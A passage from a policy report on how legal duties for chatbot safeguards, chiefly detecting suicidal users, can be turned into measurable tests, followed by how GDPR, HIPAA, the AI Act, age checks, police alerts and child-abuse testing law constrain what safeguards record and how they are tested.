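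## Whether a legal duty can be turned into a pass-or-fail test

The six approaches differ in who decides when a safeguard is good enough. Chinese standards set pass marks, the EU requires companies to set their own, and US bank supervisors and most state chatbot laws rely on someone's judgement. With a pass mark, a company knows in advance what it must achieve, but it may then do only enough to pass the test.

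All twelve state companion chatbot laws include some version of a duty to detect suicidal intent, and failing to detect it can be fatal. New York's first law requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). An engineer can't test "reasonable efforts" directly. The company has to define the event, collect conversations, label them, decide how many errors to allow, test the whole product and repeat the test after release. Its choices at each step can change the result.

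### Defining the event

A member who tells the insurer's chatbot that she plans to end her life tonight clearly expresses suicidal intent. "Everyone would be better off without me" is less clear. "I can't sleep and I've stopped seeing my friends" does not express suicidal intent, though a counsellor would want to know more. The company must decide which of these messages count.

A pass-or-fail test must also specify whether to count messages, conversations or users. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a safety layer built by Sword Health, a digital health company that employs most of them. The layer reads the whole conversation, checks any suspected risk a second time and tells the chatbot how to respond. In simulated conversations labelled by psychologists, it detected 92 percent of the risky conversations but only 57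 percent of the risky messages.

Much of that difference comes from timing. When more than one psychologist saw a risk, they placed its start at the same message in only 61 percent of conversations. The layer raised its alarm at or before the labelled message in 57 percent of risky conversations, and within one message of it in 71 percent. A product that passes when testers count whole conversations would fail under a law that required detection "at the first sign". Allowing a delay of one message might be a sensible compromise, since the psychologists disagree by that much.

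### Collecting and labelling conversations

Real conversations show how users write, but few of them contain a crisis. If one in 1,000 does, the insurer would have to read about 300,000 random conversations to find 300 crises. Many companies therefore write difficult test cases instead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on its deliberately hard tests do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's 91 percent score on suicide and self-harm is therefore not the share of suicidal users who get a good reply.

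A model can also play the user. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined VERA-MH, a public test of this kind developed at the mental health company Spring Health. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5. The users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the intended level in only 37 percent of ratings. This is a serious weakness because a chatbot is most likely to miss people who only hint at suicide.

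Experts then label the conversations, and how well they agree depends on the question. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the psychologists in the Sword Health study reached 0.79 on whether a conversation contained a risk, but 0.43 on whether the chatbot had escalated properly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that their priorities (safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context) were coherent but incompatible, so an average of their scores may describe a reply that none of them would choose.

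Narrower questions help raters agree. Bentley's clinicians reached an agreement score of 0.77 after training on a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. But such a test measures whether replies follow the form, and experts with other priorities might have written a different one.

Test results also depend on the rule for combining psychologists' labels. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if any one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority instead, the share of alarms about harm to others that were correct fell from 84 to 55 percent, although the product had not changed.

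### What a clean result proves

Suppose the insurer tests its chatbot on 300 crises and it detects all of them. The true miss rate may still be above zero. If the chatbot misses a share *p* of crises, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest plausible miss rate, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

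(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1 percent.

The shortcut 3/*n* works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 crises without a miss. To meet a looser limit of 5 percent with the same confidence, the insurer could miss at most 8 of 300 crises, although 5 percent of 300 is 15.

The trials must be independent. If the insurer made its 300 conversations by rewording 30 scripts ten times each, and the chatbot treats every version of a script alike, the insurer has effectively run 30 trials, and the limit is about 10 percent. The 90 conversations in Bentley's study used ten user profiles, so they probably provide less evidence than conversations with 90 unrelated users would.

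Evaluators can also easily calculate the rate for the wrong group. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, the company that employs most of them. In a random sample of 600, clinicians found that every user at risk had received crisis resources. With no failures in the sample, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.5 percent of all conversations. However, only six of the 600 contained suicidal or self-harm content, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54 percent.

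The same sample would be even less useful to the insurer. If one conversation in 1,000 is a crisis, even a chatbot that missed every crisis would meet a limit that allowed missed crises in 0.5 percent of all conversations. The limit has to be a percentage of crises, so testers must find enough of them.

### Changing the threshold

Testers describe a filter by its sensitivity, the share of real crises it flags, and its specificity, the share of other conversations it does not flag. Suppose a filter has 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, and one conversation in 1,000 is a crisis. In a million conversations, the filter flags 950 of the 1,000 crises and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 conversations, so only about 9 percent of the conversations it flags are real crises.

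The medium row below repeats that result. The other rows use invented but plausible rates for the same filter at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Detections | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |
| Medium | 95% | 99% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| High | 80% | 99.9% | 800 | 200 | 999 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 150 more crises, with about 60 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it further, to low, catches another 40, with about 1,000 extra false alarms for each.

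The best threshold depends on what the law requires after an alarm. A helpline number below the reply barely inconveniences a user who doesn't need it, so a low threshold makes sense. If a nurse must spend three minutes on each alarm, the low threshold would take about 2,550 hours of work per million conversations, and the medium one about 550. If the company must call a relative, even the high threshold would lead to more mistaken calls than justified ones. A statute that requires both a referral and escalation to a person may therefore need two thresholds.

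A second check can improve the trade-off. Both Ash and the Sword Health layer use a fast classifier to flag messages and a slower model to verify them. If the second check kept 98 percent of the real crises flagged at the low threshold and cleared 90 percent of the false alarms, the product would detect 970 crises with 4,995 false alarms. It would detect more crises than at the medium threshold and raise fewer false alarms, but the company would have another component to test.

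A pass mark should limit both errors, as China's cap on refusals and the FDA's proposed tests do.

Limited staff time can also change a threshold. During their audit, Stamatis and colleagues had a model screen each conversation four times. In September 2025, clinicians reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged at least once and that Ash's own filter had missed. This was more work than the clinicians could sustain, so in December the researchers required three flags, which cut the number for review from 276 to 68. They could defend the change because none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags had turned out to be a failure. An inspector could assess that reasoning far more easily than a statement that only called the threshold appropriate.

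### Testing the whole product

Ash's filter missed 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed suicidal or self-harm content. The model provided crisis resources anyway in 77 of them, so the whole product failed in three. Testing only the filter would have made Ash look much less safe than it was. Testing only the model can make a product look safer than it is, for example when a company rents a careful model and then instructs it to discuss only insurance.

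*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş et al., 2026) argues that financial institutions should not approve a product on benchmark scores alone. Benchmarks usually test a model or a task in isolation, but a product also fetches documents, assembles prompts, calls other software and hands difficult cases to people. Any of these steps can fail even when the model performs well. Public benchmarks also leave out a bank's own products, documents and customers. The paper proposes several kinds of evidence, which could apply to a crisis safeguard as follows.

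| Evidence | What the tester would check |
|---|---|
| The user's message and the final reply | Whether the user saw a helpline |
| Some internal records | Whether the filter raised an alarm, and at what score |
| The full sequence of steps | Whether the handover to a nurse happened, and how quickly |
| A replay with one part changed | Whether the user would still have seen a helpline with the filter off |

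The replay is particularly useful because it shows which part needs repair. Payzun and colleagues also want results reported by category, because averages can hide rare, severe failures. They draw on their experience of validating such systems but report no experiment, so their paper doesn't prove that this approach finds more failures. The results from Ash at least show that a component and a whole product can have very different failure rates.

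Their argument also means that a pass no longer holds once the product changes. A new model may score higher on a benchmark and still refuse differently or follow instructions less reliably. They want new tests on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations whenever the model, prompt or filter changes. After release, the insurer could copy the design of the Ash audit, in which a model screens many conversations and clinicians read the suspicious ones plus a random sample of the rest. The sample should reveal some failures the model misses, but it would have to be very large if only one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis.

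### When signs of distress build up slowly

Most tests put the danger in one clear message. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Each scenario used the same 21-message conversation about everyday tasks. The user mentioned five signs of distress, such as poor sleep and withdrawal from friends, either all in the last message or one at a time over the course of the conversation. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable response, and they hardly lowered it when the signs were spread out.

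| Model | Met the standard when all signs came together | Met it when the signs were spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The pass mark strongly affects these figures. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71 percent of conversations, but the support workers usually expected something firmer. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product would add, so the companies' own chatbots may do better. Still, the conversations differed only in how the user disclosed the same problems, so the drop is hard to dismiss.

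*TherapyProbe* (2026) describes a similar weakness with suicidal thoughts. Three chatbots passed tests in which the thoughts were stated directly, but failed to escalate properly when simulated users disclosed them indirectly over several messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations. Its published example involved users asking for instructions for self-harm, a more explicit signal than poor sleep. OpenAI says it has since worked with experts on "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT take earlier context into account.

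The signs in Peart's scenarios do not include explicit suicidal intent. The New York and California duties apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a chatbot could ignore all five signs and still comply. A legislator could widen the duty to cover these signs, but applying it would then depend on the judgements about which experts agree least.

### Models as judges, and tests that models have seen

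Clinicians cannot read every test conversation, so companies often use another language model to grade replies. In Bentley's study, the main grading model's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with one another. Yet the four models tested as graders caught only 77 to 85 percent of the clinicians' "highly harmful" ratings. If a grader misses one failure in five at random, finding no failures in 300 crisis conversations supports an upper limit of 1.25 percent on the failure rate, instead of 1 percent.

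The bigger danger is that the errors are systematic. Payzun and colleagues list ways grading models can go wrong, such as favouring long or confident answers and preferring replies from their own model family. Several graders may also have the same weakness and agree on the wrong answer. Running the same grader again doesn't help much, because in Bentley's study each model gave nearly the same ratings every time. Bentley and colleagues recommend that companies avoid letting a model grade itself and consider combining graders from different families.

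A Claude model graded the replies in Peart's study and two other Claude models came out best, so the grading needed a human check. A researcher scored 80 of the replies without knowing how the user had disclosed the signs, and those scores closely matched the grader's. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain a gap this large, although 80 replies are a small share of the total.

Public tests can also be contaminated, meaning that a model has trained on the questions. In *Beyond Simulations*, every model scored close to 100 percent on SimpleSafetyTests, a public set of plainly dangerous requests. On another set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, three of the same models gave harmful replies between 12 and 58 percent of the time, depending on the model and subject. The near-perfect scores alone cannot show whether they reflect safer models, easy questions or contamination.

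A tester can check whether a model has learned the test by writing new questions of equal difficulty. If the model scores 99 percent on the public questions and 85 percent on the new ones, it probably has. Sealed test sets, which the FDA has asked about, reduce this risk, but outsiders can check a public test such as VERA-MH more easily.

### Benchmarks built from legal texts

Some researchers have tried to derive tests from the law itself. COMPL-AI, an early attempt by ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, translates the principles of the EU AI Act into 18 technical requirements. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for reading test results in light of the Act, reports that COMPL-AI links only 12 of these requirements to public benchmarks and that its creators state it is not official auditing software. The paper is unrelated to VERA-MH. AIR-Bench,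 another early benchmark, took its risk categories from government regulations and company policies and tested whether models refused requests in each category. Both mainly test models, so a good score would not show whether the insurer's filter, instructions and helpline work together.

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) divided the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, into chains of connected clauses. For each chain, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one case that the law would permit and one that it would prohibit. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR. The researchers used half the cases to train their own model, and tested it and ten existing models on the rest.

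Guessing would score about 50 percent. The existing models scored 48 to 60 percent on the AI Act and 48 to 68 percent on the GDPR, while the specially trained model scored 67 and 77 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 59 percent on the AI Act cases, although it had generated them. Three doctoral students rated a sample of the cases as closely aligned with the law, but no court or regulator had decided any of them. The low scores may partly reflect ambiguous cases or wrong labels. The specially trained model may also have learned how DeepSeek writes a "prohibited" case, since its training and test cases came from the same source.

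Later benchmarks test other legal skills. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models assess an AI system's compliance with several of the Act's high-risk duties. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 open-ended questions about the Act to three general assistants and five specialised ones, and found that the specialised ones did not always give better answers. Models with these skills could help a compliance team find gaps in its documents. But a model that explains the Act's oversight rules correctly may still miss a suicidal user, so these scores cannot replace a test of how the product behaves.

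### Which duties suit a test

A test works best when people agree on what counts as a failure and can observe it. The table shows how well duties from several of the approaches meet that standard.

| Duty | How well a test works | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Very well | The notice either appears or it doesn't |
| Give the recorded reasons for refusing a loan | Well | A tester can compare the reply with the record |
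| Refer a user who explicitly mentions suicide | Well, with enough cases | Experts mostly recognise the event, and the referral is visible |
| Respond to distress that builds up slowly | Partly | Testers can vary how users disclose it, but experts differ on when and how to respond |
| Avoid excessive flattery | Partly | Testers can measure praise, but nobody has agreed how much is excessive |
| Ensure effective human oversight | Partly | Testers can plant errors and count how many reviewers catch, but the law sets no minimum |
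| Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Poorly | Someone has to decide which harms are acceptable |

A regulator could reasonably set a pass mark for detecting explicit mentions of suicide. It would need to specify what counts as a crisis, how experts label it, the limits on misses and false alarms, and the confidence required. For flattery or slowly building distress, requiring companies to publish their measurements and defend their choices would be more sensible, because a pass mark would imply more agreement than exists.

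Even a good pass mark can't settle every legal question. A filter with 95 percent sensitivity might pass, yet it would miss 50 of the 1,000 people in crisis in the earlier example. A regulator can use the score to decide whether the product may stay on the market, but a court hearing a claim from the family of one of those 50 people would still have to judge whether the company should have caught that case.

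## What safeguards may record, keep and be tested on

The audit of the mental health chatbot Ash relied on 20,000 stored conversations, which users probably regarded as private. Companies have reasons to keep such conversations under safety rules, but also reasons to delete them or not store them under privacy rules.

The insurer has safety reasons to keep records of its chatbot's conversations. It can't find a crisis that its filter missed unless it keeps some of the messages the filter let through. To connect a member's remark about poor sleep with one about giving away her belongings a month later, it needs a record of both. If she dies, her family and the authorities will want to know what the chatbot wrote. The EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems serves these purposes.

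The same records also put members' privacy at risk, because they reveal who is depressed, pregnant or drinking heavily. Thieves could steal them, a court could demand them, and an insurer that also sets health premiums has a motive to look. Members who suspect this may stop mentioning their most serious symptoms, and the chatbot would then give them worse advice, so protecting privacy can contribute to safety as well as limit it.

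### What GDPR and HIPAA require

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, covers the insurer's German members. The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers its Californian members. HIPAA applies to health plans, most health care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It usually doesn't apply to general chatbots, so it protects a message about chest pain sent to the insurer's chatbot, but normally not one sent from a consumer ChatGPT account.

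Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. One such basis is a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, issued an opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024) after the Irish authority asked how companies could justify relying on legitimate interest. The board accepted this basis in principle, according to heise online's *AI and the GDPR*.

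An insurer needs more than a legitimate interest to use health data. The board's guidelines on web scraping (EDPB, 2026) restate the general rule that a company using sensitive data needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) as well as an ordinary legal basis. Those exceptions include explicit consent and care by professionals bound to secrecy. The insurer must also collect only the data it needs, delete them when it no longer needs them, and use them only for the purpose for which it collected them. For example, it could not use a member's request for medical advice to raise her premium.

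HIPAA is more permissive about a company's own use. It lets the insurer use health information for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include assessing quality, so the insurer can usually check its safeguards without asking each member for permission. For purposes other than treatment, it must generally limit itself to the minimum information necessary.

Neither law prohibits sending patient data to a cloud model. The GDPR requires a contract that makes the model's developer a "processor", which may use the data only on the insurer's instructions. It adds conditions if the data leave Europe. If the developer trains its own models on the messages, it is no longer just a processor and needs its own legal basis.

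HIPAA requires a similar contract, called a business associate agreement. The US health department confirmed in 2016 that companies may store and process patient data in the cloud under such an agreement, which must set out the permitted uses and require the provider to protect the data, as the law firm Hunton explains. A provider that holds only encrypted data, without the key, still counts as a business associate and needs an agreement, according to Healthcare Innovation's *OCR Offers Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes a settlement with an organisation that had put data on more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without an agreement.

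### One message, from filter to deletion

Suppose a member writes late at night, "My chest has felt tight since morning, and honestly I wouldn't mind not waking up." The table shows the main rule that applies at each step as her message moves through the product.

| Step | If she is in Germany (GDPR) | If she is in California (HIPAA) |
|---|---|---|
| The filter scores the message for signs of suicide | The insurer needs a legal basis and an exception for health data, and must have told her about such checks | The check counts as treatment or health care operations |
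| The model receives the message | Processor contract; the insurer leaves out her name and policy number if the model doesn't need them | Business associate agreement; minimum necessary information outside treatment |
| The log records what happened | The insurer may keep it only as long as it has a need | The system must record activity involving patient data |
| A nurse reviews the conversation | Only staff who need the message may see it | Access depends on the employee's role |
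| The insurer deletes the message | She can request deletion, but the insurer may refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the message or needs it for a legal claim | She has no general right to deletion; the developer must return or destroy its copy when the contract ends, if feasible |

The two sets of rules conflict most directly over the log. If the chatbot is a high-risk system, the AI Act requires the insurer to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Act does not specify the log's data fields, so the insurer could keep the time, the model version, the filter's score and the action taken for six months, and delete the member's words after 30 days. In the third month, an inspector could see that the filter scored a message at 0.41 and let it through, but could not read the message to judge whether that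 was a mistake.

### What each design loses

Companies can hold less data in several ways, but most of these make slow or repeated harm harder to detect. Suppose the member mentions one sign of distress on each of days 1, 12, 25, 37 and 50, all too mild to trigger the filter.

| Design | What the insurer could see on day 50 |
|---|---|
| Remove identifiers completely | All five messages, but not that one person wrote them |
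| Delete messages after 30 days | The messages from days 25, 37 and 50 |
| Store only flagged conversations | Nothing, because no message raised an alarm |
| Run the filter on her phone | Only what the phone reports back |
| Use a developer with "zero data retention" | Whatever the insurer itself stored |

**Removing identifiers** works better if the insurer replaces her name with a random code and stores the key separately. The insurer can then link the five messages, but the messages remain personal data under the GDPR. HIPAA no longer protects data once a company has removed 18 kinds of identifier, but these include nearly all dates more specific than a year, so a tester could not see whether the five signs came within a week or a year. Alternatively, HIPAA lets an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, which may allow the intervals to stay. Free text is a problem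 under both laws because a message like "I'm the only midwife on the island" identifies the writer without a name.

**Storing only flagged cases** would still produce records mostly about people who were never at risk. In the earlier example of 100,000 weekly users, the insurer would store records each week on 132 members at risk and more than 10,000 wrongly marked as possibly suicidal, but none on the 18 at-risk members it missed. It could add a random sample of unflagged conversations, but a weekly sample of 1,000 would include one of those misses only about one week in five.

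**Local filters** run on the user's device or the insurer's own servers, so no outside company sees the message at that stage. A filter on a phone has to be small, which may make it less accurate, and it can't track a member who switches to her laptop. A filter on the insurer's servers can track her across devices, but the insurer must then secure the data itself.

**Zero data retention** is a developer's promise about its own logs and doesn't cover the rest of the product. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and never logs them for customers with a zero-retention agreement. The insurer can still keep its own copy, but the developer can't search past conversations for someone who asks several companies' chatbots about the same overdose. If the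 insurer's log fails, there is no second copy.

Keeping dated risk scores for each member, without the text of her conversations, would let the insurer notice a trend over months while storing very little. The scores would still be health data, and a nurse who saw five rising scores could not tell whether they came from despair or from a university essay on depression. The insurer could keep the text for a shorter time than the scores, so that a nurse can check a rising score before the text is deleted. For harm that develops slowly, this seems a better compromise than deleting everything quickly or storing every conversation for years.

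### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A lawsuit unrelated to safety can also override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for allegedly training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered supposedly temporary chats and outputs served to paying business customers, as Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

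The court reasoned that even short-lived data can become important evidence once a lawsuit begins, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. A few days later, it refused to reconsider because it thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate. OpenAI called the demand an overreach that broke its privacy promises to users. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business customers who paid to use its models, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention.

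The two sides then agreed to end the general duty. Judge Ona Wang approved the change on 9 October, effective 26 September, as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts. The agreement excluded older data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In October 2025 OpenAI still held data from April to September, which it said only a small legal and security team could access.

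If the insurer had used an ordinary business account that summer, OpenAI would have kept its members' messages because of a copyright dispute that didn't involve the insurer. Because a court can order a company to stop deleting logs, the insurer shouldn't promise members that every copy disappears after 30 days, unless its developer stores nothing and so has no logs to preserve.

### How age checks work

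State laws that require age checks, or that make a company's duties depend on a user's age, create another kind of sensitive record. Methods of checking age differ in how much they reveal about the user and how easily a teenager can get around them.

| Method | Main weakness | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user states a birth date | A child can lie | Low |
| The user uploads an identity document | A child can borrow one, and some adults have none | High, since the document reveals name, address or photograph |
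| Software estimates age from a face | Errors near the age limit | A facial image, even if the company soon deletes it |
| The company infers age from past use | Needs a history, and can mistake an adult's interests for a child's | Continuous analysis of behaviour |
| The phone or app store sends an age range | Wrong if the parent set up the account wrongly or shares the device | Low for the chatbot, but the app store must know the age |

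Facial age estimation has the best published error rates. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, evaluated six programs, and the best average error on a set of visa photographs was 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for female faces. Newer programs may do better, but an average error of this size can easily put people near 18 on the wrong side of a cut-off at that age.

If the errors followed a bell curve with that average, about 30 percent of 16-year-olds would appear to be 18 or older and pass the check. If the company accepted only people who appeared to be at least 25, about 1 percent of 16-year-olds would pass, but about 78 percent of 22-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age another way. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors vary with age, but a stricter face check does send more adults to document checks, which intrude more on their privacy.

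In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age. A safer design would delete the document after the check and keep only the result, the method and the date. An auditor could still confirm that a check took place but, without the original documents, would have to measure the error rate by testing volunteers whose ages are known.

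Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would require age checks for social media accounts and for pornographic content, including on chatbots. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the checks must be effective, protect privacy and destroy the data afterwards. The firm considers it an open question whether existing technology can do all three. The bill sets no maximum error rate. LeBrun's *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* (2026) reports that by November, a growing number of advocacy groups had warned of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities.

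### Telling the family or the police

Some safeguards go further and pass information to someone outside the company. China's rules, for example, require companion services to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. OpenAI offers a voluntary version for adults, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes:

1. The user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept.
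2. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, without any transcript.

Parents can also receive alerts about linked teenage accounts. The worst problem with compulsory alerts is that they could go to a relative the user fears. The adult version avoids this because users nominate the contact themselves. But it can't help anyone who never switches it on, and an hour may be too long to wait for someone in immediate danger.

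Violence towards other people is a harder case, because an attacker will not consent to a warning. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had already banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over worrying conversations, but the shooter opened a second one. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company's reviewers had recommended telling the police and that its leaders had refused. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported that no court had tested the allegations. In its reply, OpenAI called the attack an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained committed to working with law enforcement. It had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

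California courts have recognised since the 1970s that psychotherapists may have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) explains that nobody has yet applied such a duty to an AI company. A therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while a chatbot company has millions of users and mostly sees text. But British Columbia alleges that human reviewers had examined the account in its case and wanted to act, which would make OpenAI's position more like a therapist's.

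False alarms are the main reason for caution. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning an attack. A filter that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If reviewers cleared 99 percent of these, the company would still report about 100 innocent people to the police, along with at best nine dangerous ones. The second account illustrates the risk of keeping too little data, since a company that deletes everything about a banned user cannot recognise that person if they return.

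Existing privacy law permits some warnings. HIPAA allows the insurer to alert someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat, if the insurer believes in good faith that this is necessary, but does not itself require the alert. The GDPR's exception for protecting someone's life covers health data only when the person concerned is incapable of consenting. If a member can consent but refuses, the insurer needs another legal ground, perhaps in national law.

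Canada's bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm themselves or someone else, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available right then. The bill would not require companies to call the police. They would have to describe any procedure they have for alerting the police and publish how often they use it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that a new regulator could issue guidance on when to alert the police.

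An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions criticizes even this indirect approach, warning of the incentives for chatbot companies that act as intermediaries between users and the police under unclear duties and large penalties. The government's review of the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. The bill had not become law when the government tabled that review in October.

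### Testing on patient records and sensitive data

Real messages test a safeguard better than invented ones, but testing with them is another use of personal data. Under HIPAA, the insurer can generally treat such a test as quality assessment. If it sends the messages to an outside testing service, it needs a business associate agreement with that service, even if it already has one with the model's developer.

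The GDPR also requires a contract with a testing service. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-FACETS* that testing on medical records through an outside service is unlawful if the company has no processing agreement with that service. This is narrower and more accurate than their claim elsewhere in the paper that such testing creates "irreconcilable conflicts" with data-protection rules. Some measures in their open-source tool run entirely on the company's own server, while those that use a language model as a judge contact outside services.

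The local measures in that tool are less useful for judging safety. Several of them compare the words of a reply with those of a reference answer, and "you should call an ambulance" differs from "you should not call an ambulance" by only one word. The insurer could instead run a judge model on its own servers, which costs more but keeps the records in-house.

Bias tests need data that companies often avoid collecting. Suppose the insurer tests its chatbot on 2,000 emergencies, and the chatbot recognises 90 percent of them. It could have recognised 92 percent of emergencies among 1,800 members of the majority and only 72 percent among 200 members of an ethnic minority. The insurer can't see this gap unless it knows who belongs to each group, and the GDPR treats ethnic origin as sensitive data.

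The AI Act therefore allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, limit access and reuse, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It also may not give other parties access to the data, which could rule out using a judge model in another company's cloud. In its 2025 Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

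### When the test itself is a crime

The strictest limit concerns child sexual abuse material. A company can't freely test whether its image generator can produce such material, because any such image the test produces is illegal. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, acknowledged that UK law blocked companies from running these tests or exposed them to serious legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

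The UK responded with a scheme for authorised testers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers can make regulations that give approved organisations a defence when a test would otherwise be an offence. They could approve AI developers as well as charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images. The defence doesn't protect unapproved companies, even if they mean well. According to Hanson's letter, it can also cover tests for extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming children.

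The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not developers of ordinary models that others misuse. The official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks the offence as not yet in force.

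In September 2025, no US federal law protected people who test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Arkansas law allows these tests, but a state exemption does not protect testers from federal prosecution. In Congress, the Safe Cloud Storage Act would limit the liability of companies that store abuse material for the police (congress.wiki, 2026), and another bill would give limited protection to companies that screen their training data. Neither bill provides for testing what a finished model can produce.

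American companies therefore rely on indirect tests. They can check whether an input filter blocks a request before the model generates an image, but this doesn't show what the model would produce if the filter failed. They can also check whether a model can produce images of children and, separately, images of adult nudity, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. Removing one of the two from the training data may not prevent this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses.

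Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption for testers. The main objection is that offenders could pose as safety researchers. She would limit the exemption to a company's employees and contractors, which would exclude most impostors but also independent researchers. The Justice Department could act sooner by promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022. However, a later administration could withdraw the promise.

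## Who answers for the safeguard when the model is rented and keeps changing

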